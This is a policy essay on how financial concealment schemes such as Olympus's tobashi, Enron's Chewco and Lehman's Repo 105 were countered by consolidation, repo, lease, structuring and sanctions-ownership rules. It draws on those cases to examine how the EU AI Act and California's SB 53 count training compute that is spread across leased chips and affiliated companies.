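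Olympus had been able to record the investments at their original cost, but a new accounting standard would require it to show them at fair value, roughly their market price, in its accounts for the year to March 2001. Its managers responded by transferring the investments to other owners so that Olympus would not have to report them.

Hideo Yamada, who ran the finance department, and his colleague Hisashi Mori planned the transfers with two outside advisers. By March 1998 the advisers had created two Cayman Islands funds, Central Forest and Quick Progress, which Olympus did not consolidate. The funds needed a great deal of money to buy the losing investments at book value, and only Olympus had a reason to provide it.

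### How Olympus financed the buyers

The money reached the two funds in several ways, most of which left an ordinary-looking asset in Olympus's accounts:

| Asset in Olympus's accounts | How the money reached the funds |
|---|---|
| Government bonds at a bank in Liechtenstein, up to ¥35 billion | The bank lent Central Forest about ¥30 billion against them |
| Units in an investment fund run by the same bank, about ¥35 billion | The fund passed money through other entities, and ¥19.4 billion reached Quick Progress |
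| Deposits at two banks in Singapore, about ¥45 billion in 2001 | The banks lent to special purpose vehicles, which passed the money on |
| A share in a venture capital fund, ¥30 billion | The fund bought notes (a form of debt) from Quick Progress, up to ¥32 billion |

By March 2001 Olympus had moved about ¥64 billion of losses to Central Forest and ¥32 billion to Quick Progress. GlobalCapital's *Olympus fraud reflects poorly on Japan’s governance* reports that three European banks were involved in the arrangements. Mori misled at least one of them, telling the Liechtenstein bank that Olympus needed the loans for a secret takeover in Europe. He also made sure the bank's statements would not show that Olympus had pledged its bonds.

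The venture capital fund invested in more than 30 companies, so it had a real purpose as well as a hidden one. Its financial year ended on 31 December, and Quick Progress usually returned its money around 20 December so that the accountant who checked the fund would find cash in the bank. Transfers lasting a few days, like Lehman's, thus helped keep the losses hidden all year.

Olympus's auditor came close to uncovering the scheme on 30 September 1999, when it received a tip about tobashi. Yamada and his colleagues first denied it, then admitted to one deal, which they cancelled the same day. At the auditor's insistence, Olympus recorded a special loss of ¥16.8 billion and gave up the type of account involved. The auditor believed this had dealt with the problem, but the much larger transfers were already under way.

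The pledged deposits gave the auditor another chance to discover the hidden losses. Auditors write to a company's banks to confirm its balances, and the standard Japanese form also asked whether the company had pledged its deposits as security. The banks confirmed only the balances, which were correct even though Olympus could not freely spend the money, and the auditor did not ask again. Shareholders later sued the auditor, partly over this omission. According to the judgment, the Courts of Japan's *損害賠償請求事件* (2024), the auditor argued that foreign banks often replied in this way and that Olympus had plenty of cash and no apparent need to borrow. The court dismissed the claims.

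### Filling the hole

To recover its pledged deposits, Olympus eventually had to get the funds' loans repaid, but the funds held assets worth far less than they owed. Yamada and Mori decided that Olympus would overpay for acquisitions. The extra money would go to the funds, which would use it to repay their debts and return Olympus's investments. In Olympus's accounts, the overpayment would become goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the acquired company's net assets. Olympus could then write off the goodwill over several years, making old investment losses look like an ordinary takeover cost.

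In March and April 2008 Olympus paid about ¥60 billion for shares in three small Japanese companies, Altis, Humalabo and News Chef, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Overview of the Loss Separation Scheme* (2012). Connected funds had bought the shares earlier and sold them to Olympus at inflated prices. Shareholders who sued the auditor said that about ¥55 billion of the price was goodwill and that the companies' business plans assumed sales would grow 12- to 30-fold in five years.

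The purchase of Gyrus, a British medical device maker, provided the rest. Olympus hired a firm belonging to one of the two advisers and agreed to pay it partly in options and warrants, which are rights to acquire shares. The firm sold these rights for $24 million to a Cayman company that the same adviser had set up. The Cayman company exchanged the options for preference shares in Gyrus, and Olympus bought those shares for $620 million in March 2010. According to the 2024 judgment from the Courts of Japan, the shareholders who sued the auditor put the adviser's total fee at about 39% of the price of Gyrus. The auditor replied that the fee had been 12.3% in the last year it audited, which ended before Olympus bought the preference shares.

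The auditor objected to these prices in the winter of 2008–09. Olympus commissioned a report from outside experts, who found no misconduct, and the auditor approved the accounts. Olympus then replaced the auditor. The directors who were not part of the scheme also had several chances to stop the payments but approved them. At one meeting, the board approved part of the scheme in 15 minutes, according to the Jamaica Observer (2011).

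### How the scheme came to light

In July 2011 a Japanese magazine questioned the prices of the acquisitions. Michael Woodford, who had recently become president, asked an outside accounting firm to investigate and challenged his fellow directors. They dismissed him on 14 October. The share price fell sharply, shareholders demanded answers, and Olympus appointed the third-party committee on 1 November. Within a week the company admitted that it had been hiding investment losses since the 1990s.

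The committee reported on 6 December that Olympus had hidden losses of ¥117.7 billion as of 2003, or ¥134.8 billion with the costs of running the scheme, according to The Japan Times' *Olympus must clean up its act* (2011). *Remarks by Shozaburo Jimi, Minister of State for Financial Services* (2011) notes that Olympus corrected five years of reports on 14 December. In 2013 a court fined the company ¥700 million.

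Olympus's senior managers knew about the hidden losses all along. About twice a year, the finance staff gave them a paper listing each investment's official balance and its hidden loss. The committee said the cover-up lasted so long partly because outside advisers helped with it, "knowing full well that such accounting practices were illegal" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2011).

### Why consolidation missed these entities

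The five Yamaichi companies and the two Cayman funds were formally independent, but Yamaichi and Olympus bore their losses. Yamaichi's auditor relied on that formal independence, arguing that the five companies had their own bank accounts, signed their own contracts, paid their own taxes and were not subsidiaries of Yamaichi. The auditor saw them as a few names among some three million customers.

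The shareholders replied that the five companies had no offices or staff. All five were owned by one company, which ran the Yamaichi group's staff shops and dealt in golf-club memberships. Yamaichi itself owned only 5% of that company, but two other group companies owned 50% and 45%, and the group held 95% of the first and all of the second. By the shareholders' figures, the group's share was therefore 5 + 0.95 × 50 + 45, or 97.5%, and a check of Yamaichi's direct stake alone would have missed almost all of it.

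The shareholders lost their case, although a court had held in another judgment that the five companies' assets and liabilities belonged on Yamaichi's balance sheet.

At Olympus the signs of control were in contracts rather than shareholdings. Olympus had pledged its own assets for Central Forest's loans and agreed in writing to take responsibility if the money sent to Quick Progress caused problems. One of its finance managers signed for Central Forest, and Mori signed for Quick Progress. The Financial Services Agency's 2012 diagrams marked the funds as entities that Olympus should have consolidated. Even with a perfect test of control, an auditor would have needed to see the pledges and side agreements, which Olympus hid.

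Consolidation had not stopped Repo 105, though a daily average would have reduced its effect. A daily average would have changed little at Olympus, because the losses were in the funds all year. The main issue there was whether the funds' assets counted as Olympus's own. The same issue arises for training compute if a nominally separate company does part of the work on a developer's model.

A rule change disrupted the scheme once, in 2007, when new Japanese rules on investment partnerships would have made Olympus consolidate its venture capital fund. Yamada and Mori feared that the auditor would then look more closely at the fund, so they closed it that September, about two and a half years early. The Singapore arrangement, which by then also ran through a fund, continued until the financial year that ended in March 2011.

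## Financial rules that add up divided and temporary totals

Repo 105 depended on an accounting test and a reporting date, and the tobashi schemes depended on unconsolidated companies. Financial regulators have written rules against all of these devices, and against splitting a payment into pieces too small to report. The rules have caught much that earlier ones missed, but they have also added complexity, and bankers and lawyers have often responded with arrangements that fall just outside them.

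### Enron and the 3% convention

The energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, used special purpose vehicles to keep debt off its balance sheet. These are legal entities set up for one transaction or asset. US accounting practice let a company leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity, put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets, and kept that equity at risk throughout. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission set the 3% figure and intended it as a minimum.

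Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, an inquiry for Enron's board, traced how one small entity failed this test. Since 1993 Enron had run an investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, California's public pension fund. The two controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS for $383 million, and without a new partner it would have had to put JEDI's debt on its own balance sheet. It could not find an outside investor. An entity called Chewco, run by an Enron employee named Michael Kopper, bought the stake with this money:

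| Source of Chewco's money | $ million |
|---|---|
| Barclays loan, guaranteed by Enron | 240 |
| Advance from JEDI itself | 132 |
| Equity | 11.5 |

The equity was 3% of the total, but Barclays had lent $11.4 million of it to Chewco's owners. The documents' wording let Barclays treat the money as a loan and Enron treat it as equity. Barclays then demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied. Money that a lender can recover from a cash deposit is not at risk, so at most $4.9 million of the equity counted, or 1.3% of the total. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, later testified that it had known about the bank's money but not about the cash deposit.

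Chewco fell $6.6 million short of passing the test, so Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from November 1997. When Enron corrected its accounts four years later, the two entities added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and between $561 million and $685 million for each of the next three years.

Enron broke the 3% convention, but the convention was also weak. With another $6.6 million of real outside money, Enron would have had a good case for leaving all the debt off its balance sheet while still guaranteeing most of Chewco's borrowing. The control condition might not have prevented this either. Kopper managed Chewco's general partner, but he was not a senior officer of Enron, and Powers and colleagues could not say whether his control counted as Enron's.

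Banning such vehicles would have been a poor solution. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that companies had used them to manage risk since the early 1970s, and that Enron's were very unlike the normal kind. Regulators needed a test that could distinguish vehicles like Enron's from normal ones.

### Consolidation by risk, then by power

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, issued an interpretation called FIN 46 in January 2003 and revised it that December as FIN 46R. It covered "variable interest entities", broadly those with too little equity to absorb their own expected losses, or whose shareholders lack the usual powers. The party that would bear most of the expected losses had to consolidate the entity, however little of the equity it owned. If no party would bear most of the losses, whoever would receive most of the expected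 gains had to consolidate it. Enron had guaranteed $240 million of Chewco's $383.5 million, so it would have been the obvious party to consolidate Chewco.

The new test changed the behavior of banks, many of which sponsored conduits. These vehicles buy companies' loans and unpaid bills with money raised from short-term debt called commercial paper. Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that the volume of conduits' commercial paper began to fall when FASB first proposed the rule, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it. They also found that these banks carried out costly restructurings to avoid consolidating their conduits.

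One way to restructure was to sell the risk that the test measured. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* described notes that passed most of the expected losses to hedge funds, which would then have to consolidate the whole deal. For example, a conduit might hold $1 billion of safe assets on which its accountants expect $4 million of losses. An investor who agrees to bear slightly more than half of those expected losses takes the whole $1 billion off the bank's balance sheet, even if the bank still runs the conduit and has promised to lend to it in a crisis.

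Expected losses were hard to estimate. An executive at Mellon, a US bank with $1.2 billion in conduit assets, told the magazine CFO that in 12 years the bank had never come close to a loss, but that "clearly zero wasn't going to cut it with the accountants". Mellon had to work out a figure from rating agencies' data on defaults and downgrades. Asset Securitization Report, a trade newsletter, noted that because the calculation included management fees, a firm that only managed a pool of loans might have had to consolidate it even if it owned little or none of the equity.

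The financial crisis showed how much risk had stayed with the banks. In December 2007 Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet from investment vehicles it had sponsored, although it had no contractual duty to rescue them. FASB then proposed rewriting the test and abolishing an exemption for certain passive vehicles, according to IAS Plus, an accounting news site run by Deloitte.

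The result was SFAS 167, which took effect in 2010 and replaced the calculation with a judgement. A company must consolidate a variable interest entity if it both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant to the entity. Under the similar international standard, IFRS 10, a company controls another entity if it has power over that entity, is exposed to returns that vary with the entity's performance, and can use its power to affect those returns.

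Neither standard sets a percentage threshold, so a bank can no longer avoid consolidation just by selling a small share of expected losses. But the outcome is less certain, because two competent auditors can disagree about which activities matter most. A broader test also brings in assets that pose little risk to the reporting company. Ronen and Sagat (2009), in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*, objected to bank regulators' plans to base capital requirements on the enlarged balance sheets. They pointed out that SFAS 167 itself lets banks separately present assets that do not add to their risk.

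The lesson of FIN 46 for training compute is that if a rule attributes an affiliate's work to a developer only above an exact share of funding or ownership, companies can structure their arrangements to stay below that share.

### Repos as loans

Consolidation would not have caught Repo 105, as Lehman's use of its London affiliate showed. FASB instead changed the test that had allowed Lehman to book a loan as a sale. It explained the existing rules to Congress in April 2010 and published a draft amendment that November, according to the law firm Orrick.

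The final amendment, in 2011, removed the condition about whether the seller held enough cash to replace its securities. If an agreement entitles and obliges the seller to buy back the same or very similar securities at a fixed price before they mature, the deal is a loan, whether the haircut is 2% or 5%.

Richard Fuld, Lehman's former chief executive, gave Congress a different view of the buyback. He argued that Lehman could have sold $50 billion of securities a day outright, so it must have had a business reason to buy them back (House Financial Services Committee, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, 2010). Under the amended rule the reason is irrelevant, because a seller who must buy the securities back next week at a fixed price has kept the risk of owning them.

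The words "before they mature" left a gap. In a repo-to-maturity, the repo ends on the day the bond does, so the seller never gets the bond back and could still record a sale, even though it bears the loss if the issuer defaults. MF Global, a US broker, had financed about $6.3 billion of European government bonds this way when it failed in October 2011. In 2014 FASB required companies to treat these deals as loans too. It also required them to disclose other transfers that they book as sales if an agreement with the buyer leaves them with substantially all of the exposure to the securities. This disclosure rule addresses problems like Lehman's failure to disclose, since it applies even when the sale treatment is correct.

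Treating every repo as a loan inflates the balance sheets of firms that do a lot of low-risk business. Fuld told the committee that the often-quoted figure of 30 for Lehman's leverage was misleading, because half of the balance sheet consisted of short-term financing for clients with "very little, if any, risk". Lehman's own net leverage measure was meant partly to exclude such items. A total that includes everything is harder to manipulate, but it often needs a second figure to be informative.

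### Leases on the balance sheet

A company that signs a 20-year lease on a building owes money much as a borrower does, but until 2019 most leases stayed off the balance sheet. US rules treated a lease as a purchase if it covered at least 75% of the asset's life, or if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value. Companies wrote leases that fell just below these thresholds. Enron went further and sold its Houston headquarters to a special purpose vehicle, then leased it back.

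The International Accounting Standards Board estimated in 2016 that listed companies had about $3.3 trillion of lease commitments, more than 85% of them off the balance sheet. Its new standard, IFRS 16, and the US equivalent, ASC 842, took effect for listed companies in 2019. Both require the customer to record an asset, the right to use the item, and a liability equal to the present value of the payments:

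liability = payment₁ / (1 + r) + payment₂ / (1 + r)² + … 

Here r is the interest rate. Five yearly payments of $10 million at 6% give a liability of $42.1 million, which is less than the payments' $50 million total because later payments are worth less today.

The standards differ on how the cost appears in the income statement, but they leave out much the same things. The table applies them to variations on that contract:

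| Contract for the same equipment | Liability at signing ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Five years, fixed payments, equipment available now | 42.1 |
| Five years, half the payments fixed and half dependent on use | 21.1 |
| Five years, all payments dependent on use | 0 |
| One year, with renewals the customer is not reasonably certain to use | 0, if the company uses the exemption for short leases |
| Five years, fixed payments, equipment delivered next year | 0 until delivery |
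| Five years of a service for which the supplier chooses and can swap the equipment | 0 |

The last row follows from the definition of a lease, which requires the customer to control the use of an identified asset. This means deciding how the asset is used and receiving substantially all of the benefit. If the supplier can replace the asset whenever it likes and would gain by doing so, the contract is for a service. Contracts for space in a data centre can be either leases or service contracts.

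Companies must give details of many of the omitted amounts in the notes to their accounts, so a careful reader can work out some of what the balance sheet leaves out. But each exclusion depends on a judgement about renewals or control, and a company that prefers a smaller liability has an incentive to sign shorter or more flexible contracts. Sometimes these contracts really do reduce what the company owes, because it can leave after a year. The smaller liability is misleading, though, when the company could leave but plainly never will.

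### Averages instead of one day

None of these accounting rules changes the date on which a company reports. Averaging does, by making a few unusual days count for only a few days. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of repo borrowing for most of a 90-day quarter but cuts it to $40 billion for five days around a reporting date:

| When the bank cuts its borrowing | Quarter-end figure ($ billion) | Average of three month-ends | Daily average |
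|---|---|---|---|
| Last five days of the quarter | 40 | 80 | 96.7 |
| Last five days of every month | 40 | 40 | 90 |

Averaging month-end figures works against a bank that makes its accounts look better once a quarter, but not against one that does so every month. Averaging daily figures works in both cases, but the bank must then produce reliable totals every day.

There is good evidence that banks respond to whether they must report a quarterly average or only a quarter-end position. Benjamin Munyan's *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015) studied tri-party repo, a US market in which a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender. Dealers owned by non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from it at each quarter-end, about a tenth of the market. Munyan linked this to reporting rules, because US banks had to report averages while many foreign banks reported only the quarter-end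 position. Foreign and US banks differ in other ways, but few of those differences would produce a dip that occurs every quarter-end and reverses within days.

After warning about window dressing in 2018, the Basel Committee required large banks to disclose a second leverage ratio that uses daily averages for repos and similar deals. In 2024 it proposed also using averages, instead of year-end figures, for the yearly scores that decide which banks count as globally important and must hold extra capital.

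Quarterly averages miss borrowing that stays hidden all quarter, as part of Lehman's Repo 105 borrowing did. They also obscure short peaks, because a bank that doubles its borrowing for one week raises its quarterly average only slightly. This is why regulators also keep a minimum that applies every day.

### Cash reports and the offence of structuring

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Customers could avoid this by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones, so the rule requires banks to add them up. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, a bank must combine all its domestic branches and treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Deposits made over a weekend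 count towards the next business day.

A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon therefore triggers a report, but could make the same deposits on Monday and Tuesday without triggering one.

The rule for cash received by businesses uses a longer period. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business must add up payments for one transaction, or for related ones, over 12 months. A dealer who sells a car for $24,000 in six monthly payments of $4,000 must report within 15 days of the third payment, which brings the total to $12,000. The count then starts again, and the sixth payment triggers another report. This rule is a better model for a compute threshold than the bank rule, because it follows one project over time instead of one customer for a day. It also creates new disputes over which transactions are related.

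No period or definition catches everything, and a bank cannot add up transactions that it does not know about. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each, so no single bank had anything to report. US law makes it a separate offence to structure transactions to evade a reporting requirement (31 U.S.C. § 5324). Unlike the reporting requirement, which depends on amounts, the offence depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who banks $9,000 a day because that is what the shop takes has done nothing wrong, but one who holds back part of the takings to avoid a report has committed a crime, even if the money is legal.

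Purpose is hard to prove, and requiring less proof has led to seizures of money from legal sources. The Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the tax authority had seized money, and found that the money was legal in about nine in ten. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting such seizures to money from crime or money structured to hide another crime.

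Separate companies also make totals harder to add up. US banks may generally presume that two separately incorporated businesses are different persons even if they share an owner, unless the bank learns that they are not really independent, for example because one pays the other's bills. Under a similar presumption, Yamaichi's five companies, each kept below the audit limit, could have been treated as separate unless someone learned that they were not independent.

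### Adding up owners

Sanctions law faces a more acute version of this problem. When the US Treasury freezes a person's assets, the freeze must also cover that person's companies, but officials cannot list every company. The *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the sanctions, covers any entity in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Adding their stakes together was new, so a company in which two blocked persons held 30% each now came under the rule. According to an analysis on the legal news site JD Supra, the change was likely to affect many sanctions programmes and require more caution from companies.

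For chains of companies, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb compares the rule to a light switch. An entity that is at least 50% owned by blocked persons is itself blocked, and all of its holdings then count in full. Below 50%, its holdings count for nothing. The results can look odd:

- A blocked person owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of another. The second company is blocked, although the person's share of it is only 25%.
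- A blocked person owns 49% of one company, which owns all of another. The second company is not blocked, although the person's share of it is 49%.

The shareholders who sued Yamaichi's auditor multiplied the stakes along the chain, which avoids this but requires more information. OFAC's all-or-nothing threshold is easier to apply, which matters because exporters and banks must apply it thousands of times. Its weakness is that it gives owners an incentive to reduce their stakes to just below the threshold, a manoeuvre that the magazine Financial Advisor describes as popular among sanctioned billionaires.

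OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) responds to this behaviour by warning that a transfer on paper does not unblock property if the blocked person keeps an interest in it. Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire, moved a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his young children, and OFAC concluded that he still had an interest. The warning signs, none of which is decisive by itself, include prices that make no commercial sense, transfers to relatives, and sales just before or after sanctions begin.

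Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance on “sham transactions” erodes the Fifty Percent Rule for ownership* (2026) objects that the guidance blurs a line businesses had relied on. The law firm notes that the cases rest on who originally supplied the money and who could influence decisions, rather than on evidence of hidden ownership. The complaint is fair, but if the 50% rule were the only test, sanctioned owners could avoid it by transferring shares to relatives.

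The US Commerce Department copied the Treasury's test in 2025 for export controls. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with US-controlled goods without a licence. Previously the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, and officials had to keep adding new companies by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the affiliates rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign entity owned 50% or more by listed ones. In the bureau's example, one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%, so the rule covers the firm and any company of which it owns half.

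Below 50%, a significant minority stake or a shared director is a warning sign that calls for further checks. The bureau expected only about 200 more licence applications a year from the changes to its two main lists, but most of the burden comes from having to find out who owns each customer, because exporters can no longer rely on a list of names. They are liable for mistakes even if they acted in good faith, and if they cannot establish the ownership, they must resolve the doubt or obtain a licence.

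The affiliates rule is not in force in December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025, after about six weeks, which is too short a time to judge how well it works. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Until then, the older standard applies, and a separately incorporated subsidiary is again outside the restrictions unless the bureau lists it.

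A different ownership test now applies to rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for use in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so renting through a new subsidiary in a third country does not avoid the requirement. But "significant" implies a quantity, so someone must still decide whether to add together the computing that several subsidiaries of the same parent rent.

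## The view that model-based thresholds already count leased and affiliated compute

The US export rule on rented chips is based on the customer, so someone has to decide whose rentals to add together. AI safety laws in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea instead set a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Some readers of these laws conclude that leases and subsidiaries can hide very little, because it makes no difference who owned the chips or which company paid for them.

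The financial cases support this argument. Lehman, Yamaichi and Olympus each reported company totals, which change when another company takes over an asset or debt, but a model's training compute does not fall when another company does part of the training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on rented chips with 8×10^25 FLOP, and another company in its group then fine-tunes it with 3×10^25. Counted by company, both amounts are below a 10^26 threshold, but the model's total is 1.1×10^26, which exceeds it.

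This works only if the wording of the law really does follow the model. The European wording does so more completely than the American.

### What the European rules count

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on models "with systemic risk", which are roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this class when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. "Its" refers to the model, and the sentence doesn't mention a company, a hardware owner or a reporting date.

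The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that the "cumulative" total covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (using a model to write training material) and fine-tuning. A recital is not itself a rule, but courts use recitals to interpret the Act's articles.

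In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned this into instructions for developers. It decided against a complete list, because training methods change too quickly, and set a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then gave examples on both sides of the line:

| Computation | Counted? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that directly update the model's parameters | Yes | Pre-training and fine-tuning both do this |
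| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples the developer throws away |
| Training older weights that the developer merges or reuses | Yes | Weights are the model's learned parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Developers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
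| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | The parent is the model whose outputs the new one learns from |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | A reward model scores the main model's answers during training |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | The repeats add nothing to the result |

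The rule on discarded samples can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, a developer might pre-train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then use it to generate 6 trillion tokens of practice text and train it further on the best tenth. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token.

| Stage | All samples counted (10^24 FLOP) | Only the kept samples counted (10^24 FLOP) |
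|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Writing the practice text | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| Training on the best tenth | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Total | 10.56 | 9.48 |

Under the Commission's rule, the model is over 10^25. The Commission reasons that the developer could not have picked the best samples without generating the rest.

The Commission similarly adds together the compute used to train models whose weights are later merged. If a developer averages the weights of two models that each took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, the combined model starts with 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so training with shorter, faster number formats does not reduce the count.

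People who hold this view emphasize that both lists include or exclude items based on whether the work improved the model or whether the data was public, not on who owns the chips. A company that leases equipment can report a liability of $42.1 million or of nothing, depending on how it writes the contract, but the chips perform the same number of operations either way. Hiring someone else to do the work doesn't remove it from the count either, because the Commission treats later development "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's life. Different rules apply when an unconnected company modifies the model.

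Critics have a stronger case against the exclusions. A model distilled from a parent that took 5×10^26 FLOP to train may inherit much of the parent's ability, yet might need only 5×10^24 FLOP itself. The parent's training does not count towards the new model's total. Only the operations the parent performs to generate private training data would count. The exclusion of reward models matters more than it used to, because developers now put much more computation into the later stages of training, where reward models are used.

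These gaps are real, but they don't depend on leases or subsidiaries, because a developer that owned all its chips and had no affiliates could leave out the same items. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk, which brings the heavier duties, even when its total is below 10^25. The criteria include the size and quality of the model's training data, its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

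The wide count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission also uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and for that threshold it counts only the operations that directly update the parameters.

### When the European duty begins

Unlike the rules Lehman and Yamaichi faced, the European duty has no reporting date to plan around. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold or is going to.

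The notification must give the figure in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it. Providers may choose their own method, but the Commission expects them to record their assumptions and the uncertainty.

A provider can argue that a model over the threshold is not dangerous in the relevant way, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine. The duties still apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

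These detailed counting rules come from guidelines, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says are not legally binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could ask the court to rule that discarded samples, for example, are not computation "used for" training. It would be much harder to argue that leased chips don't count, because the article itself covers the computation used for training and makes no exception for rented machines.

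### Amendments and enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus, the Act's first big revision, did not change how training compute is counted. This regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and, among other changes, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned apps that create fake nude images. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the counting rule, and the consolidated Article 51 shows no amendment.

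The threshold figure may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. At the time, the Commission had not committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". A higher figure would release some models from the heavier duties, but the method of adding up their computation could stay the same.

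The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out these powers article by article. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

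The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August, and it still seems to prefer cooperation where possible. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises an AI Office document that puts technical discussions with companies before formal powers.

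These are early steps, and a request for information falls far short of a ruling. But they show that providers no longer calculate the total only for themselves.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a "frontier model", a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. The revoked federal Executive Order 14110 used the same figure. Because integer operations count too, the total does not depend on which kind of arithmetic the chips perform.

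The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries tasks and receives a score. A model that used 9×10^25 operations in pre-training and 2×10^25 in later stages is therefore over the threshold, even if the developer ran those stages months later on another provider's chips.

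Unlike the European guidelines, SB 53 does not specify whether the compute used for synthetic data, discarded samples and merged weights counts toward the total. A developer could argue that generating training data is preparation for training and falls outside the count. A regulator could answer that the statute's list of what the total "shall include" is not exhaustive.

The law's definition of a frontier developer creates a more awkward problem for this view. It covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train it. Together, these phrases cover a developer from the first day of a training run if it plans to use that much computing power. The definition also covers training on leased chips, because a customer that rents chips for a training run uses their computing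 power. A company that only leases out the chips is not covered, because it has not trained a model.

The wording is less helpful when affiliates split the training. If two companies in the same group each do part of it, the model can pass 10^26 operations although neither company alone has used that much. The wording probably exists for a good reason, to spare a small firm that makes minor changes to somebody else's frontier model. SB 53 has no express rule on affiliates that share training, though a court could decide that the company in charge of the project had "used" all the compute that went into it.

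This omission is surprising because the drafters did include affiliates in the revenue test. A "large frontier developer", which has extra duties, must have had gross revenues of more than $500 million "together with its affiliates" in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $30 million of revenue is therefore a large developer if it is controlled by a company with $2 billion of revenue. If that company is only a minority investor without control, its revenue does not count.

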